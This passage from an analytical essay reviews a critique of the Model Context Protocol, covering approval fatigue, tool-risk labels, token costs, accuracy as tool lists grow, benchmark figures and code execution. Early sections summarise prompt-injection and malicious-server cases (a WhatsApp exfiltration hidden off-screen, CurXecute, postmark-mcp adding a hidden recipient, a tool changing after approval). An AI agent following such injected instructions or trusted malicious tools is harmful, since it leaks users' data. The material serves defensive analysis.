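The usual answer to these problems is to have the user approve each tool call. Shankar thought people would stop reading the requests. If most of a user's tools are harmless, the user may get into the habit of confirming everything, or switch the confirmations off ("YOLO-mode"), and the agent could then delete their holiday photos. He had no figures for how often this happens. Supabase recommends manual approval but also warns that user fatigue "will happen".

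Approval can also fail when users pay attention. In Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration, the user was asked to approve the message. The request showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi", with the stolen chats far off to the right in a box with no visible scrollbar. In the CurXecute attack, Cursor ran the new command before the user could reject the edit. The postmark-mcp server added the hidden recipient after the user had approved the email, so there was nothing to notice. Approval works best when the harmful step is visible and out of place. Attentive users might have stopped the Supabase demonstration, for example, because a request to list tickets gives no reason to write to one.

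Users might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them, but an assistant that asks less often needs to know which tools are dangerous. The March 2025 version of MCP has optional annotations that let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive. Shankar was still right that MCP had no controls for tool risk, because the protocol did not require assistants to act on these labels.

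If an assistant skipped approval for every tool labelled read-only, a malicious server could avoid the user's review by mislabelling its tools. Even an accurate label doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe. The fact-of-the-day tool could truthfully have been labelled read-only, because the genuine WhatsApp tool sent the messages. A search tool is also read-only in the ordinary sense, but it can still send a medical record to a stranger.

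Fogel proposes a check that does not require trusting the server. The assistant would store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it and ask for approval again if the definition changes, much as Cursor now does with its list of servers. This would have exposed Deadbugz after the third call, but not postmark-mcp, whose malicious line was in code that the assistant never receives.

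## The cost and reliability of agents with many tools

Tools also cause problems when there is no attack. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the assistant sends it the whole conversation each time, including every tool description and every earlier result. A tool's description therefore uses tokens even if the tool is never called, and its results use more tokens in every later request. One question from a user can lead to many requests, because each tool call usually requires another.

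### What a tool costs

*Everything Wrong with MCP* puts the cost of 1 MB of tool output at about $1 for every request that contains it. A megabyte of plain English is about a million characters, or 250,000 tokens at four characters each. In April 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 75 cents for that megabyte, so Shankar's figure was fair. For any newer model, the cost is a quarter of its price per million input tokens.

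A full megabyte would not have fitted into that model's window of 200,000 tokens, so the figure is more useful as a rate. A 100 KB result, or 25,000 tokens, cost 7.5 cents per request, or $1.50 over twenty requests. Prompt caching makes this much cheaper, because the provider stores the opening part of a conversation and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. At Anthropic's 2025 rates, storing text cost a quarter more than the normal price and reusing it cost a tenth of the normal price, so the same twenty requests came to about 24 cents. Shankar's estimate ignores caching and is too high for a conversation in which requests follow each other quickly. But caches expire, and a server that changes its tool descriptions mid-conversation can force the provider to process everything again. Cached text also takes up as much of the context window as any other text.

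The space that tool descriptions take up is often the bigger problem. In August 2025, Huntley estimated in *too many model context protocol servers and LLM allocations* how much of a coding assistant's context window GitHub's popular MCP server used. The assistant's own instructions took about 24,000 of the model's 200,000 tokens, leaving 176,000. According to Willison's summary, GitHub's server then added 93 tools and used another 55,000 tokens, nearly a third of the remaining space, before the user had typed anything.

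Other counts are similar or higher. *Tool descriptions are eating up all your AI tokens* (2025), from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes how a request for a GitHub project's ten latest issues used 102,000 tokens because the assistant also sent the descriptions of 114 tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) repeats Anthropic's report of set-ups that used more than 134,000 tokens. The number of tools only roughly predicts token use, because descriptions vary in length and models split text into tokens differently. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the same 120 network-management tools took 56,000 tokens with one splitting method and 166,000 with another.

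Server authors can reduce the number of tokens their servers use. GitHub's server took up almost 50,000 tokens at its launch and 23,000 by October 2025, according to the developer Peter Steinberger (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model's mistakes also raise the cost. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes loops in which each failed call makes the assistant resend the history, until the conversation exceeds the context window.

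### Accuracy as the tool list grows

Shankar expected assistants to get worse as users connected more and larger servers. He argued from experience, but several groups have since tested the idea by giving models the same tasks with longer lists of tools.

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM, 2025) placed the right tool at different positions among randomly chosen others, in lists of about 49 to 741 tools. On simple requests, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% in the best condition to 76% in the worst. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, ranged from 93% to 22%, and Mistral Large's fell to zero because it began inventing tool names.

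Tests with real MCP servers showed the same split between strong and weak models. *MCP-Universe* (2025) connected models to seven servers with 94 tools in total, most of them irrelevant to the task, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11%. In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) increased the number of servers from 6 to 15. Weaker models did worse, but the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed. The researchers stopped at 15 servers partly because OpenAI accepted no more than 128 tools per request.

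The largest test is more recent. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to 150 ordinary tasks in travel, finance and customer management. They compared seven gateways, programs that sit between an assistant and its MCP servers. Four of these pass the full list of tools to the model, and three let the model search for tools when it needs them. With GPT-5.4 the averages were:

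| | Full list, no extra tools | Full list, 1,500 extra | Search, no extra tools | Search, 1,500 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |

The full list multiplied the tokens by 28 but lowered success by only four points, a small difference given that Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment once. Adding 500 tools did not lower success. With the older GPT-5.1, success fell ten points when the number of extra tools rose from zero to 1,500.

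However, Zheng and colleagues had removed any tool that resembled the ones a task needed, so their experiment measures only the effect of unrelated tools. Similar tools do more harm. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, found that agents scored 9.8 points lower with a full set of 170 tools than with a basic set of six. The decline was uneven because it came from tools that offered nearly the same analysis with different units or assumptions. Even five tools can be too many. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 87.1% of the time when it always saw five candidates, and 93.1% when a small program adjusted the length of the list to the request.

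Shankar was therefore right that more tools make agents more expensive and less accurate, though his claim about cost has held up better than his claim about accuracy. For the strongest models of 2026, a few hundred irrelevant tools mostly waste money and time. Mistakes are a greater concern when tools overlap, such as when someone connects three servers that all search documents.

He predicted that applications might make users pick a subset of their tools, and Cursor and Cline, another coding assistant, did limit users to 40 tools at a time. Since then, assistants have begun to select tools themselves. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave many tool descriptions out of the prompt and give the model a tool for finding them. Another agent, Hermes, does this only when the descriptions would fill more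 than a tenth of the context window.

Tool search works poorly with some models. With GPT-5.1, the gateways that relied on search completed 47.5% of tasks even without extra tools, compared with 75.3% when the model received the full list. In one of these gateways, the model kept calling tools that did not exist. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) suggests that newer models search too broadly, since GPT-5.5 found 90% of the tools it needed, but four out of five of the tools it retrieved were irrelevant. Search also improves security, because a poisoned description cannot influence a model that never receives it. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools and their data succeeded 31% of the time with search and 47% with the full list.

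### The 16% figure

To show that using tools is hard in itself, Shankar wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete only 16% of the airline tasks in Tau-Bench. In these tasks, the model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated passenger, following a written policy and changing bookings with tools. It passes if the database ends up in the right state.

A footnote to the essay explains that 16% is a pass^5 score, the share of tasks that the model solves in all five attempts. The main text does not mention this, so readers will naturally take the figure for the success rate on a single attempt. A model with a 70% chance of solving every task on each attempt would have a pass^5 of 0.7^5, or about 17%, so a fairly capable agent could score 16%.

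Anthropic's results, from which Shankar took the figure, show that Sonnet 3.7 solved 41.2% of tasks on a single attempt and 16.0% on all five attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 1% on all five. The actual score is higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. For example, a model that always solved 16% of the tasks and had a 30% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt would get almost exactly these two scores.

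Shankar defended pass^5 as the most honest measure because results vary so much between runs. That is a good reason to report it, and an airline would want an agent that gets the same request right every time. But "can successfully complete only 16%" wrongly describes a model that completed 41% of tasks on the first try.

The figure also provides little evidence about MCP, because Tau-Bench supplies a fixed set of tools and does not test what happens when users add more. Anthropic substantially improved the results, to about 58% on a single attempt and 34% on pass^5, without changing the airline's tools. It gave the model a place to write down its reasoning between calls and some examples of how to reason about the policy.

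Agents have improved since, although the later figures come from different tasks and cannot be compared directly with Shankar's. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score on LiveMCP-101, at 58%. The top three models in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which uses real MCP servers, pass between 78% and 82% of tasks. Nearly two thirds of the failures it diagnosed were reasoning errors rather than faulty tool calls. Shankar's point about consistency still applies, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing each task would pass five independent attempts in a row only about a third of the time.

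### Questions the tools cannot answer

A capable model can still fail because it has the wrong tools. Shankar imagines a Google Drive server that can list, read, delete and share files, and a user who asks for "the FAQ I wrote yesterday for Bob". The agent lists the files, finds neither "Bob" nor "FAQ" in any title, and reports that the document does not exist. The server's developer could fix this with a tool that searches inside documents, but that may mean building and maintaining an index.

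Then the user asks how many times they have written "AI" in their documents. The agent opens about thirty files, runs short of context and gives the count for those thirty. The answer depends on every document, and each one has to pass through the model, so an ordinary search tool would not help. A larger context window would help only partly. When Kate and colleagues lengthened tool results from 10,000 tokens to 80,000, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% overall, and by 10 to 20% on questions that required filtering or combining entries.

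Shankar blamed the assumption that one set of tools can suit every assistant. This criticism does apply to MCP, because its main attraction is that a company can write one server for all assistants. Developers can still write better tools under the protocol, but if they don't know which assistant will call the server, they have to guess what that assistant needs.

Shankar's complaint about unstructured output was more directly about the specification. In April 2025 a tool could return only text, images or audio, and it had to return the whole result at once. That left no good way to send a passenger updates on a booked car or to preview a social media post.

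The maintainers have since filled most of these gaps. The June 2025 version let servers declare the structure of their results in an `outputSchema` and ask the user for information during a call. The November version let servers send the user to a web page to complete a sensitive step, much like the confirmation link Shankar had proposed, and added experimental support for long-running tasks. In January 2026, an extension called MCP Apps let tools display interactive forms and previews inside the conversation. Users benefit only if both the server and the assistant support these features.

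### Letting the model write code

In July 2025 the programmer Ronacher argued that a model should write a program for a calculation instead of doing it directly, because a person can check the formula and rely on the computer for the rest. Anthropic applied a similar idea to MCP that November, in a proposal that Willison summarised and praised. In this proposal, the assistant turns each MCP tool into a small code file. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a program that calls the tools, which runs outside the model's context.

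Anthropic's example copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the first tool returns the transcript to the model's context, and the model must write it out again as input to the next tool. If the model writes code instead, the transcript goes straight from one service to the other. This saves tokens, gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake and keeps private text out of its context. The same method would solve Shankar's counting problem, since a program can open every file and return one number.

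*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested this approach with three small open models on 119 simulated office tasks, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. Code reduced token use by 70 to 90%. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for Qwen and from 36% to 56% for Nemotron, while Gemma's small gain could have been due to chance. In a smaller trial with 2,000 tools, ordinary MCP could not run because the tool descriptions did not fit in the context window, but Qwen completed nine of ten tasks with code. The tools were simulated and responded instantly, so the savings with real services may differ.

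Rai also found that removing handwritten notes on what each tool returns cut success with code by 23 points for Gemma and 40 for Nemotron, to well below their scores with ordinary tool calls. This gives some support to Shankar's complaint about unstructured output, for a reason he had not mentioned. He was thinking of people who need to see a booking, but a model writing code also has to specify which field contains the price. Rai did not test whether the `outputSchema` declarations of real servers would work as well as the notes.

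Code execution has its own risks, because somebody has to confine the programs the model writes. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared the two methods on ten real MCP servers. According to Rai's summary, code execution used fewer tokens and reduced delay but gave attackers more openings.

### Command-line tools, Skills and a smaller MCP

Coding agents can often do without MCP. GitHub has a command-line program, `gh`, that does much the same as its MCP server, and models have already learned to use it in training. Willison estimated that it uses close to zero tokens. A model can run an unfamiliar program with `--help` to read the instructions when it needs them. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, extend this to whole procedures. A Skill is a folder of instructions and scripts, and the agent reads only a short summary until a task requires the rest.

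In *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature* (November 2025), Shankar criticised MCP servers with dozens of tools that merely copy a company's programming interface, and wrote that he had moved Jira, AWS and GitHub to command-line programs. The one MCP server he still used was for Playwright, which controls a web browser and has to keep track of the page's state between steps.

Shankar now wanted an MCP server to be a small, secure gateway that handles logins, networking and security boundaries and offers a few powerful tools, such as ones for downloading raw data, taking sensitive actions under controls and running code. The agent would do the rest with its own scripts. This design avoids much of the trouble he described in April, because a server with three tools takes up little context and its developer no longer has to predict every question. It also concentrates the risk, since a tool that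 runs any code is harder to supervise than one that lists files.

Willison had likewise replaced most of his own MCP use with scripts, but in September 2026 he defended the protocol against an article calling it a bad idea from the start. He agreed that a coding agent with a terminal and unrestricted internet access has almost no reason to use MCP. But he argued that for people who want to give an agent less freedom, MCP makes it much easier to control which services the agent can reach, hide its passwords and keys from it, let users connect new services and record what the agent does.

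Hiding credentials from the agent is the strongest part of this case. An agent that calls a service from its own terminal can often read the key it uses, and injected text could cause it to send that key to someone else. A remote MCP server can avoid this by keeping the access token where the model can't read it. A company could protect command-line programs in the same way, but it would have to build that protection itself for each service. None of Willison's four needs requires a long list of tools, so his defence is compatible with the small gateway Shankar wanted.
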